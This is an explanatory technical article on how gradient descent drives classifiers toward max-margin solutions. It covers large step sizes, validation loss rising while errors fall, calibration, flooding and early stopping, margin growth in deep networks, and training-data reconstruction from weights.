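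The two-point example shows why. Suppose the loss is 1/(1 + m) instead of e^(−m), where m is the margin. Starting from zero, gradient flow gives margins of (1 + 3t)^(1/3) − 1 for the first point and (1 + 12t)^(1/3) − 1 for the second. The ratio of the second margin to the first approaches 4^(1/3), about 1.59, and the normalised margin approaches 0.783, well below the maximum of 0.894. Under the exponential loss, the second point has the same fourfold advantage, but its margin is log(1 + 4t), so the factor of 4 adds at most log 4, which becomes negligible as the margins grow.

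The hinge loss is zero for margins above 1, so gradient descent stops once every example has passed that threshold. The stopping point depends on where it started, so without a penalty on the weights, gradient descent generally does not reach the max-margin solution with this loss either.

Nacson and colleagues found that, among the losses that lead to the max-margin solution, those with an exponential tail give the fastest convergence with a fixed step size. If the slope shrinks as e^(−m²) instead, their guarantee for the gap weakens from 1/log t to 1/√(log t).

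Convergence is slow mainly because the steps shrink along with the gradient, and increasing the step size can compensate for this. Dividing each step by the size of the gradient improves the rate to log t/√t for the exponential loss, according to Nacson and colleagues. In the two-point example, the weights have a norm of only about 278 when the gap reaches 0.001, so moving along the same path at a constant speed of 1 would take about 280 units of time instead of 10^108. AdaBoost works somewhat like this, because the votes it gives a new tree depend on the tree's error rate and do not shrink as the loss falls. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that even a fixed schedule of growing steps, which does not depend on the current loss, makes the loss fall exponentially without instability.

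### Steps so large that the loss goes up

Engineers often train with larger steps than the theorem allows. The loss then rises and falls from step to step but decreases in the long run, a regime known as the edge of stability. For the average two-class cross-entropy on inputs of length at most 1, the loss is guaranteed to fall at every step only if the step size is below 8.

Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023) proved in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* that a linear classifier still approaches the max-margin direction with any constant step size, at a rate of 1/log t. Their proof requires the support vectors to span the data. The component of the weights along the max-margin direction grows like log t, while the perpendicular component stays bounded and converges to a point that does not depend on the step size.

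The exponential loss and cross-entropy are interchangeable with small steps, but only cross-entropy is safe with large ones. Suppose the data are two positive points, (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1), and gradient descent starts from the weights (0, 1) with a step size of 4. The max-margin direction is (1, 0), so the second weight is the sideways component. With the exponential loss, it goes from 1 to −8.4 in the first step and to about 10,900 in the second. Wu and colleagues prove that in such cases the exponential loss goes to infinity and the sideways component changes sign at every step. With cross-entropy, the first step takes the sideways component from 1 to only −0.85. The steps differ so much because the slope of cross-entropy never exceeds 1 in size, whereas the slope of the exponential loss has no upper limit.

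Large steps can also lower the loss faster. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, showed that the unstable phase lasts at most a number of steps proportional to the step size η. Once the average loss is below 1/η, it falls steadily, roughly as 1/(ηt). After T steps with a step size proportional to T, the loss is of order 1/T², apart from logarithmic factors. They also constructed a two-point data set on which no run with a steadily falling loss can do better than order 1/T. But they could not prove a good margin for steps this large, because their bound on the norm of the weights grows with the step size.

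A single large step on the two points from the worked example shows why the loss is a poor guide to the margin. With average cross-entropy and a step size of 100, the first step takes the weights from zero to (25, 50). The loss is then about 7 × 10^(−12), far lower than gradient flow reached at t = 1,000,000, but the normalised margin is 0.447, exactly half the maximum. With the second weight now at 50, the first must reach at least 100 for the weights to point in the max-margin direction. The gradient is so small that this would take more than 10^41 further steps.

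*Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* (Musat and Boumal, 2026) proves something similar for any separable data set and any number of classes. As the step size goes to infinity, the weights divided by the step size follow the perceptron, an algorithm that corrects mistakes and stops once it classifies every example correctly. The perceptron stops within about 4n/γ² steps for n examples of length at most 1 and a margin of γ. Gradient descent can therefore reach any target loss in that number of steps if the step size is large enough. Beyond a certain step size, larger steps mostly scale up the same perceptron solution, which lowers the loss without bringing the direction any closer to max-margin.

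For data in the plane, *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* (Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) gives a limit on the length of the unstable phase that does not depend on the step size. The phase continues only while the weights keep jumping across the region of low loss. That region widens along the max-margin direction, so each jump has to be larger than the last, and each also carries the weights forward by a fixed fraction of the distance already covered. Crawshaw and Liu conjecture that the same holds in higher dimensions.

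Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, proved that the longest possible unstable phase grows as (log η)^k, where η is the step size and k is the smaller of n − 2 and d − 2 for n examples in d dimensions. An example that has almost no influence on the updates at one moment can regain it later, and this can happen repeatedly. In their simulation with three examples in three dimensions, the loss kept oscillating after all three were classified correctly, because two of them alternately dominated the updates. Their worst-case data set changes with the step size, so the result is compatible with Musat and Boumal's, which fixes the data set before choosing the step size. Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, independently found an upper bound that is also a power of log η.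 They also found that there is no unstable phase when the inputs have length at most 1 and the margin is at least 1/√2, because no two examples then pull in opposing directions and so no step can lower any margin.

These bounds all concern the loss. The most recent result on the direction is from November 2026. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues) studied symmetric data sets in which the support vectors need not span the data. During the unstable phase, large steps can amplify the sideways part of the weights. Support vectors can remove this later, because their pull shrinks only as 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite. In sideways directions that no support vector reaches, only more distant examples can correct the weights. Their pull shrinks faster, as t^(−1.5) for an example with 1.5 times the minimum margin, and its sum over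 all steps is finite, so part of the sideways displacement can remain permanently.

Tarmoun and colleagues confirmed this in a small experiment with step sizes from one to three times the stability limit. The component in the span of the support vectors fell to the limit of numerical precision, while the other component levelled off, at a higher value for larger steps. The direction of the weights still converges to the max-margin direction because their norm keeps growing. But at any given moment in the experiment, larger steps left the weights at a wider angle to the max-margin direction, and this difference was not visible in the loss. On other data, larger steps can instead reduce the leftover displacement.

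## A CIFAR-10 network trained for 4,000 epochs: validation loss rises while errors fall

The theorem on gradient descent covers linear classifiers. To look for similar behaviour in a deep network, Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a constant step size and no regularisation, estimating the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. They also measured loss and error on validation images, which the network did not train on.

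| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Of these six epochs, epoch 50 has the lowest validation loss and the highest validation error. Someone who stopped training there because the validation loss had begun to rise would have gotten a clearly worse classifier.

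The run is much weaker evidence that errors keep falling after training error reaches zero. Validation error fell by 3.5 percentage points, 3.3 of them by epoch 400, while the network was still correcting mistakes on the training set. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000 it fell by only 0.02 points, or two images if the validation set had 10,000. It had risen by 0.7 points between epochs 100 and 200, so a change as small as 0.02 points could easily be chance. This is also a single run from several years ago, and the plot's caption gives the final validation error as 8.3% instead of 8.9%.

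The last layer's norm grew roughly with the logarithm of time, as in the linear case. Soudry and colleagues describe the training loss as falling approximately in proportion to 1/t, but the loss in their table falls faster. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, it shrank by a factor of about 3,300, while 1/t shrank by a factor of 80. Their theorem extends to a deep ReLU network if training changes only one layer, the loss goes to zero and the ReLU inputs eventually stop changing sign. Here training changed all the layers, so the theorem did not apply.

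They also did not measure a margin. They say only that "some sort of margin" might be improving, and the growing norm is not enough to show whether it was. *Position* (2025), a critique of the quantities that researchers use to predict performance on new data, tracked the path norm, a measure of a network's size based on products of its weights. With Adam, the path norm kept rising after training accuracy reached 100%, but it slowly declined with stochastic gradient descent and momentum at the same learning rate. A rising norm can therefore come from the choice of optimiser and need not mean that the classifier is improving.

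### Why the validation loss rises

A classifier that separates the training data perfectly will usually still get some new examples wrong. Suppose that a linear classifier's weights are close to ŵ log t, where ŵ is the max-margin vector, and that a validation example has a margin of m under ŵ. Its margin at time t is then about m log t. If m is positive, the example's two-class cross-entropy is about t^(−m), which goes to zero. If m is negative, the loss is about −m log t, which grows without limit. Averaged over the validation set,

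validation loss ≈ log t × average of max(0, −m).

One example that ŵ gets wrong is enough to make the validation loss grow indefinitely, even if the classifier makes no new mistakes.

The loss can also rise while the number of mistakes falls. In the earlier example with training points (1, 0) and (0, 2), gradient flow slowly turned the weights towards ŵ = (1, 0.5). Under ŵ, a validation point at (−4, 7) with a negative label has a margin of 0.5, and one at (1, −3) with a positive label has a margin of −0.5, so ŵ classifies only the first correctly.

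| Time t | Loss on (−4, 7) | Loss on (1, −3) | Total loss | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.44 | 3.21 | 6.65 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 5.54 | 7.15 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 | 8.99 | 9.11 | 1 |

The change in direction eventually corrects the first point's classification, which can reduce the loss by at most that point's initial loss. The loss on the second point keeps growing, by about 3.45 for every thousandfold increase in training time.

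Something similar probably happened on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, validation error hardly changed, while the last layer's norm grew by 36% and the validation loss by 53%. If nearly all of the final validation loss came from the 8.9% of images the network got wrong, their average loss was about 13. On an image with that loss, the network gives the correct class a probability below two in a million.

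### Overconfidence

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. Miscalibration is usually measured by the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

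Larger logits alone can ruin a network's calibration. As the logits grow, the confidence of almost every prediction, right or wrong, approaches 1, so the expected calibration error (ECE) approaches the error rate. A network that misclassifies 8.9% of images and assigns confidence near 1 to every prediction has an ECE of nearly 8.9%.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the deep networks of the time were badly overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, a 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet, an older five-layer network. They suggested as an explanation that confidence keeps growing after a network has fitted almost all its training examples, and that it can grow further in larger networks. They also found worse calibration with less weight decay, but did not claim to have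 shown causes.

In one of their CIFAR-100 runs, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test loss rose, a much larger improvement than the one late in the CIFAR-10 run. But they cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 250 and 375, so the extra epochs may not account for all of the improvement.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" proposed a simple remedy called temperature scaling. After training, it divides all logits by a single number T, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out data. This changes the network's confidence but not which class it predicts. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, it reduced the expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%, so most of the miscalibration came from the scale of the logits.

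Some newer image classifiers are underconfident instead, meaning that they are right more often than their probabilities imply. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this in three recent designs (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) when they compared them with three older ones on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the Vision Transformer, an older design (86.2% against 81.8%), but had a higher ECE (9.4% against 3.8%). Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the Vision Transformer.

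Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause. The recent networks had trained on larger image collections before ImageNet, with more regularisation and more random alteration of the images. Some regularisation methods, such as label smoothing, limit confidence directly. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the networks trained with label smoothing were the best calibrated before temperature scaling. So the pressure towards larger logits need not make a classifier overconfident if another part of training counteracts it.

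Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained network to a narrower task, can bring overconfidence back. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) notes that large models that see their training data only once are often well calibrated, but fine-tuning usually makes many passes through a smaller dataset and so risks overfitting. *M-PFT* (2026) gives figures for CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text. Averaged over ten datasets, CLIP's ECE was 4.4% before adaptation. It was 12.6% after CoOp and 9.0% after ProDA, which both tune the text prompts on labelled images. These figures are for classes absent from the tuning data, so the change of classes may explain part of the increase.

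Small differences in ECE mean little, because the binned estimate depends on the number of bins and tends to be too high (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026, *V-ECE*). ECE also does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Hekler and colleagues determined which of the two was present by plotting accuracy against confidence.

### Watching errors or holding up the loss

Soudry and colleagues conclude from their theorem and their run that engineers should use the error on validation data to decide when to stop training, not the validation loss or whether the training loss has levelled off. The validation loss may rise only because the weights are growing, while their direction is still improving.

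Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, agreed that reaching zero training error is useful but argued that pushing the loss on towards zero can be harmful. Their method, flooding, keeps the training loss near a chosen positive value b, the flood level. It replaces the loss J with

|J − b| + b.

Flooding replaces the training loss J with |J − b| + b, where b is the flood level. When J is above b, this equals J, and training proceeds as usual. When J is below b, it equals 2b − J, so the gradient changes sign and the next step increases the loss. The change takes one line of code, applied to each batch. With ten classes, if the correct logit led all the others by the same amount on every example, a flood level of 0.05 would hold that lead at about 5.2.

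Unlike early stopping, flooding lets the weights keep changing after the loss reaches b. Ishida and colleagues expected the weights to move into flat regions, where changing them has little effect on the loss. Many researchers associate such regions with better performance on new data. Plots of the loss along single directions in weight space showed that it was flatter after flooding.

The table below gives test accuracy for some of their experiments. The first two rows are averages over ten trials, with inputs from two overlapping clouds of points and only 100 training examples. Early stopping here means keeping the epoch with the highest validation accuracy. "Augmented" rows use randomly cropped and flipped images and a decreasing learning rate.

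| Data | Neither method | Early stopping | Flooding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clouds, 1% of labels flipped | 90.52% | 90.41% | 92.13% | 92.13% |
| Two clouds, 10% of labels flipped | 78.44% | 81.09% | 83.59% | 83.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.38% | 74.98% | 75.31% | 75.52% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 88.05% | 88.06% | 89.61% | 89.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.00% | 46.87% | 45.83% | 46.73% |
| CIFAR-100, augmented | 63.38% | 63.24% | 63.70% | no gain |

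Flooding helped most when many labels were wrong. The best flood level was also higher in those cases, averaging 0.32 with 10% of labels flipped and 0.17 with 1%. Results on the image datasets were mixed. Without augmentation or early stopping, flooding slightly lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but with augmentation it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.6 points. Ishida and colleagues chose the flood level from eleven candidates by validation accuracy. Flooding therefore had several chances to produce a good run while the baseline had one, which could explain some of the smaller gains.

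These results are consistent with the advice to watch errors, since Ishida and colleagues also judged their networks by accuracy. On augmented CIFAR-10, the baseline was as accurate after all 500 epochs as at its best validation epoch. Flooding produced a more accurate classifier, often while training error remained zero at the chosen flood level. With 10% of labels flipped, however, the baseline was clearly less accurate at its last epoch than at its best.

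Flooding also uses the same level for all examples. *AdaFlood* (2023) sets a level for each example, so the loss can go to zero on easy examples while staying higher on hard or mislabelled ones.

### When zero training error is already too late

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) make a theoretical case for stopping early in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. They study a two-class linear classifier with Gaussian inputs. Each input x gets the label +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w\*·x)), where w\* is a fixed vector of true weights, so even a classifier with weights w\* makes mistakes. But the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, so some set of weights fits every training label, including the unlikely ones.

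In this setting, gradient descent started from zero and stopped at the right time is calibrated. As the number of examples grows, its probabilities approach the true ones and its expected loss on new data approaches the lowest possible value. In the simpler of two versions of the result, the right time is the first step at which the training loss is no higher than that of w\*. The training loss of w\* is positive because the labels are noisy, so the rule sets a positive target for the training loss, much as flooding does. In practice no one knows w\*, and Wu and colleagues present the result as a guarantee for an ideally chosen stopping time, not as a usable algorithm.

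If gradient descent continues indefinitely, the expected loss on new data goes to infinity and the calibration error stays above a positive constant. Both happen because the weights keep growing, whatever direction they settle in. Temperature scaling could correct much of this, and an engineer who cares only about how many examples are misclassified could ignore it.

Their result on errors is harder to dismiss. It assumes that only a few components of the input affect the label, and that the number of dimensions is proportional to n log n for n examples. With high probability, every classifier that fits all the training labels then exceeds the best possible error rate by at least a constant times 1/√(log n). Halving this lower bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 examples to 10^12. Early-stopped gradient descent can reach a small excess error with only polynomially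 many examples.

The bound applies to every classifier with zero training error, from the first one that training reaches to the max-margin solution. To avoid the bound, training therefore has to stop while the classifier still misclassifies some training examples. Flooding at a level that preserves zero training error would not avoid it either. But the theorem does not compare these classifiers with one another, so errors can still fall slowly after training error reaches zero.

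In a simulation with 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, both the loss and the error on new data were low if gradient descent stopped at a suitable time, but rose as it began to fit every label. Image classifiers may or may not behave this way, depending on how noisy their labels are and what features they learn, and this model represents neither. Even for linear classifiers, other researchers have found conditions where the max-margin solution predicts well despite noisy labels.

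Wu and colleagues also show that early stopping acts roughly like a penalty on the size of the weights. They compare the weights after t steps of size η with the weights that minimise the training loss plus λ/2 times their squared norm, where λ = 1/(ηt). With small enough steps, the angle between the two is at most 45 degrees, and their norms differ by a factor of at most about 3.4.

### Separating the two parts of the validation loss

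Berta and colleagues take a middle position in *Rethinking Early Stopping*. They split the validation loss into calibration error, which a better conversion of the classifier's outputs into probabilities would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. For a linear classifier and two Gaussian classes of equal size and spread, placed symmetrically about the origin, refinement error depends only on the direction of the weights. Calibration error also depends on their scale, and for any direction that does better than chance, some scale makes it zero.

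The two errors generally reach their minimum at different epochs. When Berta and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, refinement error kept falling after the validation loss reached its lowest point. Stopping at that point therefore left the classifier less able to tell the classes apart than it would have been with more training, and it was still not calibrated.

They recommend fitting a temperature on the validation data after each epoch, keeping the network from the epoch with the lowest loss after this rescaling, and using the final temperature to correct its scale. They tested this with two types of network on three image collections, training each combination ten times for 300 epochs. It generally gave a lower test loss than stopping on the ordinary validation loss and rescaling afterwards. It also reduced the test loss more consistently than stopping on validation accuracy,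 which ignores how close each decision was. On tables of numerical and categorical data, it helped on most datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but the results were less clear on smaller ones.

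## Convolutional networks on MNIST: margin growth when all layers are trained

Soudry and colleagues did not measure a margin in their CIFAR-10 run, and their theorem covers a deep network only if training changes a single layer. In 2019, Lyu and Li proved that the normalised margin tends to grow in any homogeneous network once the loss is small enough, even if training changes every layer. They then tracked this margin for 10,000 epochs in a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images.

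### A smoothed margin

Write the normalised margin as m / r^L, where m is the smallest margin, r the norm of the weights and L the number of layers. It is awkward to analyse because the example with the smallest margin can change from one moment to the next. Lyu and Li replace m with log(1/F), where F is the exponential loss, the sum of e^(−mₙ) over the N training examples. This gives the smoothed normalised margin:

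log(1/F) / r^L

The smoothed margin is close to the true one because the smallest margin dominates the sum. F is at least e^(−m), its largest term, and at most N times that, so log(1/F) is between m − log N and m. The smoothed margin is therefore never above the true one, and it falls short by at most log N / r^L. For 60,000 images, log N is about 11, and the gap shrinks toward zero as the weights grow. For cross-entropy, −log(e^F − 1) replaces log(1/F). This is the margin at which a single two-class example would have a loss of F, and it nearly equals log(1/F) when the loss is small.

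Under gradient flow, the smoothed margin never falls again once F is below 1, or below log 2 for cross-entropy. The true margin can still fall for a while. The earlier linear example with training points (1, 0) and (0, 2) shows this if the weights start at (2, 1), exactly in the max-margin direction:

| Time t | Loss | Norm | Normalised margin | Smoothed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.271 | 2.24 | 0.894 | 0.584 |
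| 10 | 0.079 | 3.45 | 0.829 | 0.738 |
| 1,000 | 0.00124 | 8.06 | 0.858 | 0.830 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000125 | 15.77 | 0.876 | 0.862 |

Both examples start with a margin of 2, but the second is twice as long and contributes twice as much to the gradient, so the weights first turn away from the best direction. The smoothed margin still rises because log(1/F) is catching up with the smallest margin. The smoothed and normalised margins are equal in the limit, so the final normalised margin is at least as large as the smoothed margin at any time after the loss fell below the threshold.

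### Why it cannot fall

The proof splits the motion of the weights θ into a radial part and a tangential part. Let v be the speed at which the norm of θ grows, and let s be the speed at which θ moves perpendicular to θ. For the exponential loss, the proof has four steps.

1. Multiplying the weights of a homogeneous network by c multiplies each margin by c^L, so mₙ(cθ) = c^L mₙ(θ). Differentiating with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives θ·∇mₙ = L mₙ. This is Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions.
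2. Gradient flow moves the weights with velocity Σ e^(−mₙ)∇mₙ. The dot product of θ with this velocity is rv, so Euler's theorem gives rv = L Σ e^(−mₙ)mₙ. No single term e^(−mₙ) exceeds F, so every margin is at least log(1/F), and rv is at least L F log(1/F). This is positive when F is below 1, so the norm grows.
3. The loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights, v² + s².
4. The logarithm of the smoothed margin is log log(1/F) − L log r, which changes at the rate (v² + s²)/(F log(1/F)) − Lv/r. By step 2, F log(1/F) is at most rv/L, so the first term is at least Lv/r + Ls²/(rv). Subtracting Lv/r leaves at least Ls²/(rv), which is never negative.

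When the weights move outward, the loss falls at least enough to offset the larger norm, so the smoothed margin doesn't shrink. Sideways motion raises the margin because it lowers the loss without increasing the norm.

Apart from homogeneity, the proof needs only a technical condition that ReLU networks satisfy. Lyu and Li also prove a version for gradient descent with finite steps, using a slightly different smoothed margin, but this version requires outputs that are twice differentiable in the weights, which excludes ReLU networks. Neither version strictly covers their experiments, in which they trained a ReLU network in finite steps on random batches.

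The same quantities determine how fast training proceeds. Up to constant factors, the loss after time t is 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/L)) and the norm r is (log t)^(1/L). With one layer, these are the rates 1/t and log t of a linear classifier. With four layers, the loss has an extra factor of (log t)^1.5 in the denominator, which is about 51 at t = 1,000,000. The loss falls faster in deeper networks because the gradient of each margin grows as r^(L−1), so each update changes the margins more as the weights grow. The norm grows very slowly. In a four-layer network, log t must grow 16-fold for the norm to double. The raw margin is proportional to r^L, so it grows like log t at any depth.

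### The MNIST runs

The network had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and two fully connected layers, with 1,024 and 10 outputs. Lyu and Li trained one version with bias terms in every layer and another with biases only in the first, which makes that version homogeneous. They used stochastic gradient descent without momentum, in batches of 100 images. For the main results, they divided the smallest margin by the product of the four layers' norms instead of by r^L. The margin divided by r^L also rose after the network had fitted the data.

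At a constant learning rate of 0.01, both versions reached zero training error after about 100 epochs. The normalised margin then kept growing, but after 10,000 epochs it was only about 0.00018. This value is small because the product of the norms is large, so the margin's growth matters more than its size. The growth was slow because the gradient shrinks along with the loss.

Lyu and Li therefore raised the learning rate as the loss fell. For each epoch, they set it to a number α divided by the average training loss at the end of the previous epoch. They raised α by about 15% if the loss fell, and otherwise lowered it by about 7% and went through the training set again. Larger steps are possible as the loss falls because its curvature shrinks roughly in proportion, apart from a factor that depends on the norm. Since α stayed between 10^(−9) and 1, the learning rate must have been at least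 10^872 by the end, when the loss was about 10^(−882). Standard floating-point formats cannot represent a loss that small, so Lyu and Li calculated each loss relative to the previous epoch's.

With this schedule, the normalised margin reached about 0.0012 after 10,000 epochs, more than six times its value at the constant rate. The table shows results for the version with biases only in the first layer. Training error was zero in every row.

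| Epoch | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10^(−10) | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10^(−15) | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10^(−20) | 0.000130 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10^(−120) | 0.000461 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10^(−882) | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

Somewhere between epochs 107 and 935, the schedule passed the margin that the constant learning rate needed 10,000 epochs to reach.

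We can also use the losses to estimate roughly how much of the margin growth came from scale. If the losses are averages over 60,000 images, the smallest raw margin must have grown from between 12 and 25 at epoch 38 to a little over 2,000 at the end, a factor of about 80 to 170. The normalised margin grew by a factor of 21, so the remaining factor of about 4 to 8 came from growth of the norms. Most of the growth in this network therefore came from changes in the direction of the layers' weights, whereas in the two-point linear example most of it came from the norm.

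None of this made the network more accurate. Test accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, or about 20 of the 10,000 test images, and averages over ten runs also changed only slightly. Upper bounds on test error of the kind first proved for boosting become smaller as the margin grows, but with 99.3% accuracy at epoch 38 there were few errors left to remove. Lyu and Li left the discrepancy between bounds and test error as an open question. They suggested that other definitions of the margin might matter more, citing experiments by Wei and Ma in which enlarging a quantity called the all-layer margin did improve performance on new data. (Longer training did make the MNIST network harder to fool with deliberately altered images.)

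Lyu and Li repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a variant of VGGNet-16, a much deeper convolutional network. The normalised margin grew both with a constant learning rate of 0.1 and with the loss-based schedule. Test accuracy, averaged over three runs with the loss-based schedule, again changed little. On both datasets, the margin also grew in networks with biases in every layer, even though the biases make these networks non-homogeneous.

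### Where the direction ends up

The smoothed margin rises and has an upper limit, so it converges, and the true normalised margin converges to the same value. This value need not be the largest possible one. Maximising the normalised margin is equivalent to finding the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Lyu and Li prove that any direction the weights approach is, after rescaling, a KKT point of this problem. The weights then satisfy

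θ = Σ λₙ ∇mₙ(θ),

where no λₙ is negative and λₙ is zero for every example with a margin above 1. For a linear classifier, the gradient ∇mₙ is the example itself, and the equation says that the weights are a combination of support vectors.

To prove this, Lyu and Li measure progress by log r instead of time. For each unit increase in log r, the logarithm of the smoothed margin rises by at least L times the square of how fast the direction is turning. The total rise is limited, so at many moments the weights must grow while hardly turning. At those moments, the velocity Σ e^(−mₙ)∇mₙ is nearly parallel to θ, which is the equation above with each λₙ proportional to e^(−mₙ).

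Lyu and Li did not prove that the direction converges, and they constructed a smooth homogeneous function for which it circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020 that it does converge for ReLU networks, as Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) report in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*.

These results describe the limit of infinite training time. Vardi reports that in some linear networks with diagonal weight matrices, stopping at a fixed loss such as 10^(−10) can give a different kind of solution if the initial weights are large. The initial weights may therefore still affect the solution when real training ends, even if the weights would eventually approach a KKT point.

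### A KKT point with less than half the possible margin

For a deep network, the KKT conditions are necessary for the largest margin but no longer sufficient, because the constraints are not convex. Vardi and colleagues show how far a KKT point can be from the optimum using two training examples, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labeled positive. Their network has two ReLU neurons and outputs v₁ max(0, w₁·x) + v₂ max(0, w₂·x).

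Suppose the first neuron starts out active on both examples, with v₁ positive, and the second starts out inactive on both. Small changes to the second neuron's weights don't affect either output, so its gradient is zero and its weights never change. The first neuron's weights grow without limit. After rescaling, the weights approach w₁ = (0, 2) and v₁ = 2, with zeros for the second neuron. In this limit, both margins are exactly 1 and the squared norm is 8.

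A better solution uses one neuron for each example. Each neuron points towards its own example, so it is inactive on the other, and both margins are 1 at a squared norm of 3.88. With two layers, the normalised margin is the smallest margin divided by the squared norm, which gives 0.258 for this solution and 0.125 for the one that gradient flow finds.

The solution that gradient flow finds is not even a local optimum. Changing w₁ to (0.01, 1.96), w₂ to (−0.2, 0) and v₂ to 0.2 keeps both margins at 1 and lowers the squared norm to 7.92. Smaller changes of the same kind also lower the norm, so there are better solutions arbitrarily close by. The solution still satisfies the KKT conditions because these account for changes only to first order. The second neuron's weights start at zero, so it helps only if its incoming and outgoing weights change together, and the effect is the product of two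 small numbers.

The shortfall can be arbitrarily large. With (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01) as the two examples, the single neuron needs a squared norm of 200, while two neurons need only about 4. But such starting points can be uncommon. In the original example, if the neurons' initial weights point in random directions, about 0.6% of starts have one neuron active on both examples with a positive output weight and the other inactive on both. This probability is positive, as the theorem requires, but we can infer little from it about networks with thousands of neurons.

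Vardi and colleagues also identify networks with better guarantees. In fully connected linear networks of any depth, gradient flow reaches the global optimum. In two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, a KKT point is at least a local optimum if every neuron has a nonzero input on every training example. Convolutional networks do not have this guarantee, because they apply the same weights to many patches of an image. Vardi and colleagues give a counterexample with one training example and two patches, in which weights that start symmetric stay symmetric. The normalised margin is then about a quarter of what the network could achieve by using only one patch. An exactly symmetric start is unlikely in practice, so the example shows only that no general guarantee is possible. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how close Lyu and Li's MNIST network came to its largest possible margin.

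### Recovering training images from the weights

At a KKT point, the weights are a sum of gradients at the training examples with the smallest margins, so someone who has only the weights could in principle search for examples that satisfy this equation. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) did this in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, and their results are evidence that some small networks come close to a KKT point.

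Two fully connected ReLU networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, were trained on binary classification tasks. One classified 500 CIFAR-10 images as animals or vehicles, and the other classified 500 MNIST digits as odd or even. Training ran for a million epochs of full-batch gradient descent, starting from very small first-layer weights. Both networks reached zero training error and a loss below 10^(−6). Their test accuracies were 77.6% on CIFAR-10 and 88.0% on MNIST.

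To recover the images, Haim and colleagues started with 1,000 images of random noise, half with each label, and a random coefficient λ for each. They then adjusted the images and coefficients by gradient descent to minimise

‖θ − Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(θ; xᵢ)‖²,

where θ is the network's fixed weight vector, f its output, xᵢ a candidate image and yᵢ its label (+1 or −1). They added penalties for negative coefficients and for pixels outside the allowed range. The gradient of a ReLU network contains step functions, whose slope is zero nearly everywhere, so they replaced these with a smooth approximation. For CIFAR-10, the equation amounts to about 4.1 million conditions, one per weight, on about 3.1 million unknown pixel values and coefficients. After 100 runs with different settings, they compared the candidates with the training set.

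Dozens of the candidates were slightly noisy but unmistakable copies of training images. Searching instead for inputs that maximise or minimise the network's output gave only blurry images typical of a class. At most three or four of the 1,000 neurons in the first layer had weights that resembled a training image, so the network was not simply storing copies there.

The good copies were of images on the margin, as the theory predicts, since all other images have a coefficient of zero. Recovery also improved with more epochs of training, which fits the theory because longer training should bring the weights closer to a KKT point.

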